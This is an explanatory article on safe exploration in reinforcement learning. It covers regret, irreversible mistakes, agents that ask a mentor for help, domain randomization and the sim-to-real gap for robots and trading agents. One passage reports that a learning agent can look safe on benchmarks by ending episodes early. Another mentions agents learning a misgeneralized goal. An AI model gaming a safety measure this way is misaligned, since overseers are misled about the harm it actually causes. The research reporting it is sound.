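# Safe exploration when learning has real-world consequences: robots, machines and live markets

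## What exploration is and why it is cheap only in simulation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well, without being given worked examples of the right behaviour. Engineers have applied the method to board games such as Go and backgammon, energy storage and robot control.

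The *agent* is the program that makes the decisions, and the *environment* is whatever it acts on. At each time step the agent observes the current *state*, chooses an *action* and receives a *reward*, a single number. For a two-legged robot learning to walk, the state includes the angles of its joints and the tilt of its torso, the action is a target position for each motor, and the reward rises as the robot's speed approaches the speed its operator requested. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained two commercial humanoid robots this way with fewer than ten reward terms, including a small reward for every time step on which the robot has not fallen and a penalty for jerky commands. For a program that has to sell a large block of shares in one afternoon, the state is the number of shares left, the time left and the current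 prices, the action is how many shares to offer now, and the reward is the money that comes in.

An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end point. For the walking robot that means at most 20 seconds, or less if it falls; for the share seller it means one afternoon. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes, and in current work it is usually a neural network. Learning means changing the policy so that the total reward it can expect goes up. In symbols, the value of a policy π from a starting state s is

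$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over runs that start in s and follow π, r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Seo and colleagues found that 0.97 worked well for simple walking and 0.99 for copying long human movements. With 0.97, a reward 100 steps ahead keeps about 5% of its weight; with 0.99 it keeps about 37%.

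At the start, the agent doesn't know which actions earn the most reward. If it only repeats the best action it has found so far, it may keep shuffling and never learn to stride. So it has to spend some of its time on *exploration*, which means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. Exploration usually loses some reward even when nothing breaks, because most untried actions turn out worse than the best known one. *Regret* is the reward lost during learning compared with acting optimally from the start.

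### Three ways of exploring

The simplest method is epsilon-greedy. With a small probability ε (epsilon), say one time in ten, the agent picks an action at random. Otherwise it picks the action it currently rates highest. This suits a game with only a few buttons.

Taking wholly random actions suits a robot much less well, because its actions are continuous quantities and a wholly random set of motor commands would make it convulse. Instead, the policy usually computes a command and a little random noise, drawn from a bell curve, is added to it. Seo and colleagues used two algorithms that set the amount of noise differently. In FastTD3 the designers set it by hand, and low values (a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.05) worked best. In FastSAC the agent learns from data how random to be, up to a limit. A widely used implementation of that method limits the standard deviation to about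 7.4. Seo and colleagues lowered the limit to 1 because the higher one sometimes led to so much exploration that training became unstable, even though the random actions could not break anything.

Unlike these two undirected methods, a third approach steers the agent towards uncertain outcomes by adding a bonus to the reward for them. The bonus may be large for states the agent has seldom visited and shrink with each visit, or it may grow with the error in the agent's prediction of what will happen next. Another version trains several predictive models on different parts of the data and rewards the agent for going where their predictions differ. Bonuses help most when the ordinary reward is rare, since random actions may never reach it.

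None of these methods accounts for danger. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) criticizes epsilon-greedy for this, along with R-max, an algorithm that treats every unexplored action as if it were good. The paper adds that exploration following a coherent plan for a long time could do more harm than random actions. This seems right. A random action lasts one step, and the next command often corrects it, but a bonus for novelty can keep a robot heading for a staircase because it has never been there, or keep a trading agent sending orders of a size it has never tried.

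### What a simulator supplies

In a simulator none of this matters much, and the reasons are worth separating, because reality withholds each of them to a different degree.

In simulation, a *reset*, which returns the system to a starting state after a trial, takes no human effort. When the simulated humanoid of Seo and colleagues touches the ground with its torso, the episode ends and another begins, and the fall has used only a fraction of a second of computing. Real hardware usually has to be reset by hand. In the experiments of *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017), a person put a real quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) back in position after every trial flight. To protect the drone, a human pilot also took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the algorithm counted each takeover as a collision. The manual resets kept the comparison between methods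 fair, though in principle the drone could have continued flying around the room without them.

A simulator can also run thousands of copies at once, all feeding experience to the same policy. Modern simulators run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many small calculations in parallel. *Isaac Lab* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its robot simulator, describes using eight GPUs to train 16,384 simulated robot arms to open a drawer. Even a well-equipped laboratory might have only ten real arms. Together, the simulated arms completed more than 1.6 million steps a second, including the time spent on learning.

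Simulation can also run faster than real time. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for humanoids, ran a single simulated robot at 7 to 11 times real time, or 4 to 6 times with three small cameras. Running copies in parallel multiplies this speed. *Neural Control and Learning of Simulated Hand Movements* (2026) reports 110,000 steps a second for a model of the human hand, each covering 4 milliseconds. This is 440 times real time, so an hour of computing yields about 18 days of hand movement. Seo and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk over rough ground while being shoved in 15 minutes on one GPU, and *XMimic and XSoma* (2026) has since cut comparable humanoid training to under a minute on four larger GPUs.

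A simulator's speed depends on how much detail it has to compute. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry to a simulated housework competition, ran six copies of a detailed household on one GPU at a combined 33 steps a second. A second of simulated time takes 30 steps, so each copy, at about 5.5 steps a second, ran at less than a fifth of real time. For tasks like these, the simulator has almost no speed advantage, and its remaining benefit is that mistakes don't damage anything real.

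Money cannot buy that last advantage, the absence of lasting harm, in the real world. *Isaac Lab* makes this point about rare events such as high-speed collisions and hardware failures, which robots most need to experience but engineers are least willing to stage with real machines and people nearby. Similarly, a program that sells shares in a simulated market can lose everything repeatedly without costing anyone money. On a real exchange, the losses are permanent and the program's orders move the price.

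### How quickly small risks add up

A short calculation shows why an engineer cannot simply carry the same exploration over to a real machine. Suppose the agent explores by epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, so that one action in ten is random. Suppose further that the machine is fairly robust, and only one random action in a hundred does any damage. The risk on each step is then

$$0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$$

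or one in a thousand. At 10 actions a second, 10,000 steps take about 17 minutes. Over that time the expected number of damaging events is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through with no damage at all is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.000045$$

which is about 0.0045%, or one session in 22,000. On average the first damage arrives after 1,000 steps, less than two minutes in.

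Assuming independence is a simplification, because a robot that is already off balance is in more danger from the next random command than one standing still. Real damage therefore probably comes in clusters. Clustering would change the chance of a session without damage, but the expected count would still be 10 if the average risk stayed the same.

Exploring less often only partly solves the problem. With one random action in a hundred instead of one in ten, the expected number of damaging events falls to 1 and the chance of a clean session rises to about 37%, but the agent gathers exploratory experience at a tenth of the rate and may need a much longer session. A 99% chance of no damage over 10,000 steps requires a risk per step of about one in a million, a thousand times lower than in the example. A reduction that large has to come mostly from choosing *which* uncertain actions to try.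 In simulation, the drawer-opening arms in *Isaac Lab* would complete 10,000 steps in about six milliseconds. At the example's risk of one in a thousand per step, they would suffer about 1,600 damaging events every second, and each would require only a reset.

### What safe exploration means

Amodei and colleagues describe safe exploration as the problem of ensuring that exploratory actions do not have "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". Their example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

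This is a definition by weighing: some harm is acceptable if the agent learns enough from it. As a statement of what people want it is hard to fault. As an instruction to an engineer it has a difficulty, which is that nobody knows the value of an experiment before running it. Later work mostly replaces the weighing with a limit that a person fixes in advance. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, count harm separately from reward, as a *constraint cost*, and require that

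$$J_c(\pi_n) \le d \quad \text{for every episode } n = 1, \ldots, N$$

Here π_n is the policy the agent uses in episode n, J_c is that policy's expected constraint cost, and d is the maximum allowed. Wendl and colleagues accept that the agent will perform badly while it learns, which they measure as regret, but they require it to stay within the harm limit in every episode. Similarly, *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) aims to bound the probability of catastrophic failure at every iteration of training, while half-trained policies are still collecting data. *Safe exploration* is therefore exploration that keeps harm within a stated limit throughout learning, not only at the end.

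The distinction between a safe learning process and a safe finished policy is easy to lose, and one experiment makes it vivid. Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, wanted a drone that could fly indoors using a single camera. Human pilots were no use as teachers of what to avoid, because they do not fly into avoidable obstacles and so leave no record of what a mistake looks like. So the researchers sent the drone off in random straight lines until it hit something, 11,500 times, in 20 indoor environments and about 40 hours of flying. That is a collision every 12 or 13 seconds. They labelled the camera images from early in each flight as safe to continue and those from just before impact as unsafe, and trained a neural network to tell them apart. (This is supervised learning on data the drone labelled for itself, so strictly it is a neighbour of reinforcement learning,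 but the trial and error is the same.)

The resulting policy was far better at avoiding obstacles than a method that estimated depth from the same kind of image. In six test environments it flew between 22 and 115 metres on average before a collision, against 3 to 26 metres for the depth-based method, and in two hallways it went longer than human pilots without a collision. It still crashed eventually, but it was much safer than the process that produced it. Gandhi and colleagues could accept the risks of that process because the drone's protective hull was cheap and easy to replace. The same plan would be indefensible with a car or a client's money, however good the final policy.

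Inspecting only the finished policy would miss all 11,500 collisions, and benchmarks have often missed this kind of harm too. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) finds that the usual measures either ignore safety during training or give only a general impression of it. An agent can look safe by learning to end its episodes early, which leaves less time for safety violations to accumulate. The paper proposes measuring how many unsafe steps occur in a row, separately for different parts of training. Separating these parts matters because harm tends to come early, when the agent knows least. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records the point in training by which 90% of all safety violations have happened, and reports that they become much rarer in the later stages.

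Caution during learning can reduce performance. In the 2017 quadrotor experiments, the drone crashed less but performed worse when it was set to avoid uncertain outcomes more strongly.

### From the simulator to limited live use

The practical answer is to do as much of the dangerous learning as possible in simulation, where mistakes do no real damage. Amodei and colleagues list "simulated exploration" as one approach, and suggest that an agent might learn about danger in a simulator and then explore more conservatively in the real world. They doubt that simulation can ever fully replace real-world exploration, because no simulator captures a complicated situation perfectly.

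Robotics engineers usually train a policy in simulation, try it on the robot, and see where the robot behaves differently from its simulated copy. They then correct the simulator and retrain from the beginning, repeating the process until the policy is reliable. Because they may have to retrain many times, Seo and colleagues care about training in 15 minutes rather than several hours. The robot does no learning in this arrangement and only has to get through the tests without breaking.

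When learning continues on the real system, the simulator-trained policy can serve as a cautious fallback. In Wendl and colleagues' method, the learner can try its own actions as long as the harm already done in the episode, plus a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come, stays under the limit. When the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. A trading agent can similarly start with recorded or simulated markets, then move to real orders small enough that a bad one costs little.

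## Mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent that keeps learning on a real robot or in a real market will sometimes have to try things that no simulator covered. Engineers cannot rely on most of the proven guarantees about how quickly learning algorithms approach the best possible policy in these situations, because nearly all of them assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that such algorithms essentially try every possible behaviour, on the assumption that good results later can make up for bad ones now. This assumption fails for a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

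### Regret and the way back

The guarantees are about regret, the reward lost while learning. Over T steps it is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\lambda^{*} - r_t)$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and λ* is the highest average reward per step that any policy could earn in the long run. Some regret is unavoidable, so what matters is how fast it grows. If it grows like the square root of T, the agent has lost about 100 after 10,000 steps and about 1,000 after a million, which means that the average loss per step has fallen from 0.01 to 0.001. Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, describe an agent whose regret grows more slowly than T as learning something useful, because its average reward approaches the best possible. If regret stays proportional to T, the agent loses the same amount per step for ever.

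*Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) explains that many algorithms use optimism to keep the total lost reward growing slowly. The algorithm keeps a set of all the environments that fit its data and follows the policy that would do best in the most favourable of them. The reward is high if this guess is right, and if it is wrong, the disappointing result rules out some of the candidates. Each error loses a limited amount of reward and teaches the agent something, but only if the agent can recover afterwards. Otherwise a single error can reduce its reward on every remaining step.

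Theorists call an environment *communicating* if, for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other. *Ergodic* strictly means that every policy gets there, but work on safe exploration often uses the word for the weaker condition. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, use it this way, and their informal version is that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". (A Markov decision process is the standard model of a learning problem, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.)

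Recovery may be possible but slow. One measure of this is an environment's *diameter*, the number of steps on the quickest route between the two states that are hardest to connect. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that well-known optimistic algorithms require a finite diameter. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the regret that no algorithm can avoid in the worst case grows with the square root of the diameter, so a diameter 100 times larger makes this unavoidable loss about ten times larger.

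Another common assumption is that someone resets the system after each episode, so a mistake can ruin at most one episode. This is true in a simulator, but resetting a real machine cannot undo every kind of damage.

### Two unmarked doors

In the simplest environment without a way back, an agent chooses between two unmarked doors that lock behind it. It then receives a reward of either 1 or 0 on every step forever, depending on which door it chose. Versions of this example go back at least to a 2005 book by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, and Plaut and colleagues call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

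Call the doors A and B. In world 1 the good door is A, and in world 2 it is B. The agent knows all of this except which world it is in. Suppose it goes through door A with probability p. Its expected regret over T steps is then

$$R_1 = (1-p)\,T \quad \text{in world 1}, \qquad R_2 = p\,T \quad \text{in world 2}$$

The expected regrets in the two worlds add up to T, so whatever value of p the agent's designer picks, at least one world has an expected regret of T/2 or more, which grows in proportion to T. The agent learns which world it is in from the first reward, but by then it is too late to use that information.

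Adding a safe option does not restore the guarantee. Suppose the agent can also wait outside for a reward of one half per step. An agent that always waits never goes through the bad door, but it has a regret of T/2 in each world, because the good door gives a reward of one per step. No combination of waiting and choosing a door helps either, because the regrets in the two worlds always add up to T.

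An agent with no prior knowledge therefore cannot learn without risking disaster, and it can guarantee its safety only by never exploring. More computing power or a cleverer algorithm would not help, because the agent can tell the doors apart only by running an experiment it cannot undo.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel respond by requiring an exploring agent to have a sufficient chance of returning to a home state. The agent starts with a belief, which assigns a probability to each way the environment might work. They call a policy δ-safe if the agent, when recalled at a random moment, can return home with probability at least δ. The agent then chooses the δ-safe policy from which it expects to learn the most.

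The definition requires a single return policy that works with probability δ across all the environments the agent considers possible. It is not enough for the agent to be sure that a route home exists, because it may not know whether the route runs left or right, and if it cannot correct a wrong turn, it is not safe. A list of safe states is also not enough, because an action with a small risk may be acceptable once but fatal if the agent keeps repeating it.

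Checking this condition exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace the uncertain environment with an average one and subtract a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action will do. They prove that the resulting number never exceeds the true probability of getting home. If it is at least δ, the policy is safe, although the agent will also reject some safe policies. The method first finds the best return policy from every state, then the best exploring policy that keeps the penalized chance of return at least δ.

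They tested the method in a simulation of a rover on a 2 km by 1 km patch of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily drive into a crater and never get out. An ordinary exploring algorithm did exactly this and got stuck early. Over 15,000 steps, Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much each explorer reduced its uncertainty about the terrain:

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
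|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

Where mistakes are permanent, some caution can increase what an agent learns, because a stuck rover learns nothing more. Among the cautious settings, though, more caution again means less learning, and the most informative setting allows a 30% chance of losing the rover, which no space agency would accept. The guarantee is also only as reliable as the initial belief. Here that belief came from height measurements taken from orbit, accurate to about a quarter of a metre, and a rover without such a map would have started with much less information.

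### Agents that must try everything

An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if it eventually acts as well as possible from wherever it is. This is a much weaker requirement than low regret. An agent behind the bad door meets it, since every action there is equally useless. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that even this requirement is dangerous.

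They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, with no resets. They make one assumption about the real environment, which they call No Heaven: no course of action brings nearly maximal reward for ever. They then prove that, with probability 1, any event you care to name either happens or becomes permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated. (An agent that can no longer do anything that might destroy it has lost a great deal of its ability to act.)

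The proof turns on what the guarantee has to cover. Suppose the agent has tried some risky manoeuvre five times and decides never to try it again. There is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which a sixth attempt brings maximal reward for ever. The agent has promised to do well in that environment too, and its present rewards are not maximal, so it has to try again. The same reasoning applies after the sixth attempt and every later one. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, then its chance of surviving n attempts is at most

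$$(1-\varepsilon)^{n}$$

With ε at 1%, the chance of having avoided an irreversible mistake is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He later realised that by never testing this, he had given up on asymptotic optimality.

The theorem undermines the goal of guaranteeing success in every computable environment, but it isn't a forecast for actual robots. It concerns infinite time and gives no date for the disaster, and the algorithms that train humanoids today have no such guarantee. An agent that weighs risks by its current beliefs may decide at some point that further exploration isn't worth the danger. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable behaviour, even though the agent then loses the guarantee.

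### Asking someone who knows

People usually learn about deadly risks from others rather than by trying them. Several theorists give the agent a *mentor*, a person or a trusted program that can show it what to do. An agent that always asks has learned nothing, so the hard part is deciding when to ask.

Cohen and colleagues' own agent, Mentee, leaves all its exploring to a mentor. It starts with a probability for each possible environment and each possible mentor policy. The more it expects watching the mentor to change these beliefs, the more likely it is to hand over control. The rest of the time it takes the action that looks best. They prove that in the long run Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of handing over control goes to zero. This probability goes to zero because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. If it kept expecting to learn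 a lot from the mentor, it would gain infinite information, which is impossible.

In a simulated 10 by 10 grid with hidden traps, Mentee handed control to its mentor on about 7% of steps. It earned more reward than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than the mentor, which knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. But the proof shows only that Mentee's exploration is safe. When Mentee takes the action that looks best, it can still be wrong about where that action leads.

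*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses a different trigger. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its own estimate of future reward falls too low, and also occasionally at random. This agent too becomes competitive with its best mentor on almost all steps.

Both designs require the agent to keep track of probabilities over whole environments, which is rarely practical. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, need only a measure of how similar two situations are. At each step an action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes them. It can only ask the mentor, who shows what they would do. The central assumption, *local generalization*, is that advice carries over between similar situations:

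$$|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

Here μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, π^m is the mentor's policy, and s and s' are two situations. The left side is the change in that probability from following, in s, the advice the mentor gave for s'. It is at most a constant L times the distance between s and s'.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that a mentor and this assumption are still not enough. In the worst case, any agent that asks for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where the right answer in one reveals nothing about the next. An agent that rarely asks gets no advice about most sections, so it has to guess. The problem becomes solvable if we also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of rules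 simple enough to learn from examples.

The algorithm uses an ordinary learning method to predict what the mentor would do. Before acting on a prediction, the agent measures the distance to the nearest situation in which the mentor recommended that same action. If the distance is above a threshold, the agent asks the mentor, and otherwise it acts. The simple family of rules keeps the number of wrong predictions low, and the threshold limits the extra risk from each one to at most L times the threshold. The designer sets a smaller threshold the longer the agent has to operate, and the total extra risk compared with the mentor goes to zero as that time grows.

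In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the result from survival to reward. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and acts independently, so an agent that ends up behind the bad door gets no credit for doing as well as it can from there. If D is the agent's total extra risk of irreversible harm over T steps, its regret (the reward it loses relative to the mentor) is at most (T + 1) × D. D shrinks towards zero as T grows, so regret grows more slowly than T, even though the agent is never reset. They believe this is the first such guarantee for environments with an unlimited number of states and irreversible errors.

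They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and the bound on questions supports this. It grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of quantities needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, over a million steps this comes to questions on about 3% of steps when n is 1, but 53% when n is 10, and describing a humanoid robot takes far more than ten quantities. The agent also needs to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no current method does. And the mentor has to answer before the agent acts, which no human could do for a robot that is already falling over.

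*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Plaut and colleagues, 2024) reports more encouraging results from agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which agents often learn a goal that becomes wrong when conditions change. The paper compares several ways for agents to decide when to ask for help, and finds that asking consistently improved performance. CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, adds that the current methods have substantial weaknesses.

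### Are real mistakes all-or-nothing?

Real systems are rarely like the two doors. Most accidents do only partial damage and most broken things can be repaired, but this helps less than it might seem.

Suppose the bad door gives a reward of 0.9 per step instead of 0. The worst-case regret falls from T/2 to T/20, but it is still proportional to T, and the agent still cannot escape by learning. Now suppose the bad door gives a reward of 0 but opens again after 1,000 steps. The agent loses about 1,000 once, and over a long enough run the average loss per step approaches zero. The guarantee therefore fails because the harm is permanent, and severity only determines the size of the loss. The theory of asking for help also covers partial harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove the same kind of bound when the harms of each step are added up, which the later paper describes as limiting the total amount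 of irreversible damage.

A robot with a broken gearbox cannot repair itself, but an engineer can fit a new part, so whether the damage is reversible depends on whether the engineer counts as part of the system. Even if the engineer does count, the repair may take too long to help. If it takes two weeks and the robot normally takes ten actions a second, the repair lasts about 12 million steps. For a team whose whole experiment lasts 10,000 steps, the damage might as well be permanent.

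An injury to a person is worse, and a regret calculation can fail to reflect how serious it is. A robot arm that has struck someone may be undamaged and still able to return to any position. If the state describes only the arm, the environment is ergodic and the accident is one bad reward among thousands, which later good work will outweigh, even though the person may never recover. Cohen and colleagues observe that parents let children risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. An engineer has to make a similar distinction, because ergodicity in the agent's model does not show which harms people can recover from. This is a good reason to count harm separately from reward, as a constraint cost.

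An empty trading account lies between the two. Money lost on a single bad trade is gone, but the loss is finite and the agent can go on learning. Once the account is empty, trading ends, and the agent also loses whatever it could have earned later. Recovery gets harder as losses grow. An agent that has lost half its capital has to double the rest to recover, and one that has lost 90% has to multiply the rest by ten. The owner can pay in more money, much as the engineer can replace the gearbox. But unlike a robot's designer, the owner can set the exact maximum loss in advance, provided that the agent cannot borrow or take positions that could lose more than the account holds.

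### What the agent needs to know beforehand

An agent needs some prior knowledge to learn safely, and four kinds make this possible.

With a simulator, the agent can open both doors in a copy of the world and then throw the copy away. This works as long as the right door is the same in the copy as in the real world. A known safe policy gives the agent an acceptable way to act while it decides and a fallback if an experiment goes badly, but the agent can't learn from it what is behind the doors. Plaut, Zhu and Russell note that the strongest results that rely on a safe policy also assume regular resets and an agent that can observe how much harm it is doing.

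Under a smoothness assumption, similar actions in similar situations have similar results, so a robot can learn about a risky speed from slightly lower ones. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) uses this assumption to explore outwards from a set of points already known to be safe. The assumption doesn't help with the two doors, because nothing the agent can try resembles going through one. Only a helper who has seen the other side can guide the agent there, so its record can be only as good as the helper's judgement.

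## Training a robot in simulation first

Training in simulation lets a robot make its worst mistakes where they do no physical harm. This helps only if the simulator accurately predicts which actions would be mistakes in the real world, and no simulator is accurate about everything. The difference between the simulator's behavior and the real system's is called the *sim-to-real gap*. Engineers deal with it partly by improving the simulator and partly by training policies that tolerate its errors.

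Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, separate this gap from its effect on a particular policy, which they call the performance gap:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|$$

Here J is the policy's expected total reward. A simulator may get the floor's friction quite wrong without affecting a robot that walks slowly, and then the performance gap is small even though the sim-to-real gap is not. (A small performance gap isn't enough by itself, since a robot that falls over in both places has a gap of zero.)

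### From design files to the real robot

Engineers first model the robot using design files that give the shapes of its parts and how its joints connect. A physics engine, a program that computes how bodies move and collide over small time steps, uses these files to simulate the robot. Engineers then add whatever the task needs, such as rough ground, a table with objects on it or simulated cameras.

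Design files rarely include the play in a gear or the time a motor takes to respond. To find such values, engineers record the real robot in motion and adjust the simulator until it reproduces the recording. This step is *system identification*, and it covers delays and control frequencies as well as masses and friction. One measure of the match is the replay error:

$$E_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}} \right\rVert^2$$

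The recorded state at step t is s_t^real, and s_t^sim is the state the simulator reaches when it receives the same commands.

Engineers then train one policy on thousands of simulated copies of the robot in parallel. The worked example in NVIDIA's *R²D²*, a guide to the company's Isaac Lab simulator, uses 4,096 copies of the Unitree H1, a commercial humanoid. Engineers usually vary the physical parameters between copies so that the policy cannot depend on one exact set of values.

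Before trying the policy on the robot, a careful team runs it in a second simulator, because a policy that depends on the quirks of one physics engine often fails in another. *Perception-and-action system for humanoid robot task execution in construction* (2026) describes such a check for the Unitree G1 humanoid. Actions that failed in the second simulator never reached the real robot, which protected the hardware and the person supervising on site.

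If the policy then runs on the robot without further training, the transfer is *zero-shot*. Aljalbout and colleagues note that moving the robot slowly at first helps, because slow movements are less sensitive to delays and modelling errors. When something goes wrong, the engineers correct the simulator and train again.

### Randomizing friction and motor delay

Training across many simulators with varied parameters is *domain randomization*. Let ξ stand for one set of parameters and p for the distribution from which training draws them. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over the simulators:

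$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[ J_{\xi}(\pi) \right]$$

Suppose a wheeled robot notices an obstacle one metre ahead and has to stop. At speed v, with motor delay τ and friction coefficient f, its stopping distance is

$$D = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2fg}$$

where g is 9.8 m/s². The robot covers the distance vτ before the brakes respond, and friction determines the rest. To keep things simple, let the policy choose only a speed of 1, 2 or 3 m/s. The reward is the speed if the robot stops in time and −20 if it hits the obstacle. Each version of the training uses four simulators, which combine the lowest and highest friction in a range with the shortest and longest delay. The real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.4, and the real delay is 100 milliseconds.

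| Range in training | Average at 3 m/s | At 2 m/s | At 1 m/s | The trained policy on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction 0.6–0.8, delay 20–40 ms | 3 | 2 | 1 | Drives at 3 m/s, needs 1.45 m, hits the obstacle |
| Friction 0.4–0.8, delay 20–100 ms | −8.5 | 2 | 1 | Drives at 2 m/s, stops in 0.71 m |
| Friction 0.1–0.8, delay 20–300 ms | −14.25 | −9 | 1 | Drives at 1 m/s, stops in 0.23 m |

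With the narrow range, the robot can stop in time from 3 m/s in all four simulators, but the real floor is only safe up to 2 m/s. A single policy has to be safe in every simulator, so the most slippery one limits its speed. The widest range includes a surface about as slippery as ice, which limits the robot to 1 m/s. That policy is safe on the real robot but drives at half the speed the floor allows.

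In this example the penalty for a collision is large enough to rule out the faster speeds. With a smaller penalty or a rarer danger, a speed that sometimes causes a collision can have the highest average reward. Suppose the robot can stop from 3 m/s in 19 simulators out of 20, and a collision gives a reward of −10. The average reward at 3 m/s is then (19 × 3 − 10)/20 = 2.35, which is more than the 2 the robot would earn by driving at 2 m/s and always stopping. A policy that maximizes the average reward will therefore choose 3 m/s over 2 m/s, even though the robot collides in one simulator out of 20.

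Choosing the range is therefore the hard part, and engineers often do it by judgement. Ben Recht, a control and machine learning researcher at Berkeley, asks in *Reticulating Splines*, a post on his blog argmin, what the right distribution of friction coefficients would even be. One answer is to adjust the range during training. OpenAI's robot hand, the best-known early success of domain randomization, learned to turn a block in 2018 and to handle a Rubik's cube in 2019. For the cube, Akkaya and colleagues widened the range automatically as the policy became more successful, as Aljalbout and colleagues recount. Other researchers estimate the range from recordings of the real system.

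Visual variety seems to have less of a downside. *Scaling Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments by Horizon Robotics in which a policy trained in a single simulated scene did well there but poorly in new ones. Adding scenes improved its results in places it had never seen. Ai2, a research institute, has adopted this as a strategy. Ranjay Krishna, the director of its PRIOR research team, describes it as a bet that much more varied simulated environments, objects and camera conditions will shrink the gap between simulation and reality (The Letter Two, *Ai2 Rethinks Robotics Training With a Simulation-First Approach to Physical AI*, 2026). This is compatible with the stopping example because a robot can see that a kitchen has different wallpaper and adjust, but it cannot see friction or motor delay, so it has to allow for all the values they might have.

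### Where the gap comes from

Contact is probably the hardest thing to simulate. Real materials deform under pressure, and two surfaces may stick, slip and separate within a fraction of a second. To save computing time, simulators replace this with point contacts, simple friction rules or springs. In *PGDG* (2026), a two-armed robot trained on simulated data handled cardboard boxes in 40 real trials per task, and the main failure was slipping. The real cardboard gave way at its surface and edges, while the simulated cardboard was perfectly rigid, so the robot had less grip than it had learned to rely on. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) reports that even within one simulator, NVIDIA's older Isaac Gym, the same hand trajectory produced different contacts from one run to the next.

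Actuators, the motors and gears that move the joints, cause a second set of errors. Most simulators assume that a motor instantly delivers exactly the requested torque. Real motors lag, gears have play between their teeth, and a draining battery lowers the available torque when the robot is working hardest. In *DemoHLM* (2025), the controller that moves a G1's whole body followed speed commands less accurately on the real robot than in simulation, even though the researchers had modified the robot to match the simulator's configuration. *HandelBot* (2026) describes a piano-playing hand that did well in simulation but worse on a real piano, because the hand's controller and the keys behaved differently.

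Delays build up between the sensor, the computer and the motor, and wireless links sometimes lose data. In the stopping example, an extra 80 milliseconds of delay at 3 m/s adds 24 cm to the stopping distance. Delay also makes balancing harder, because a late correction may push the robot further in the direction it is already falling.

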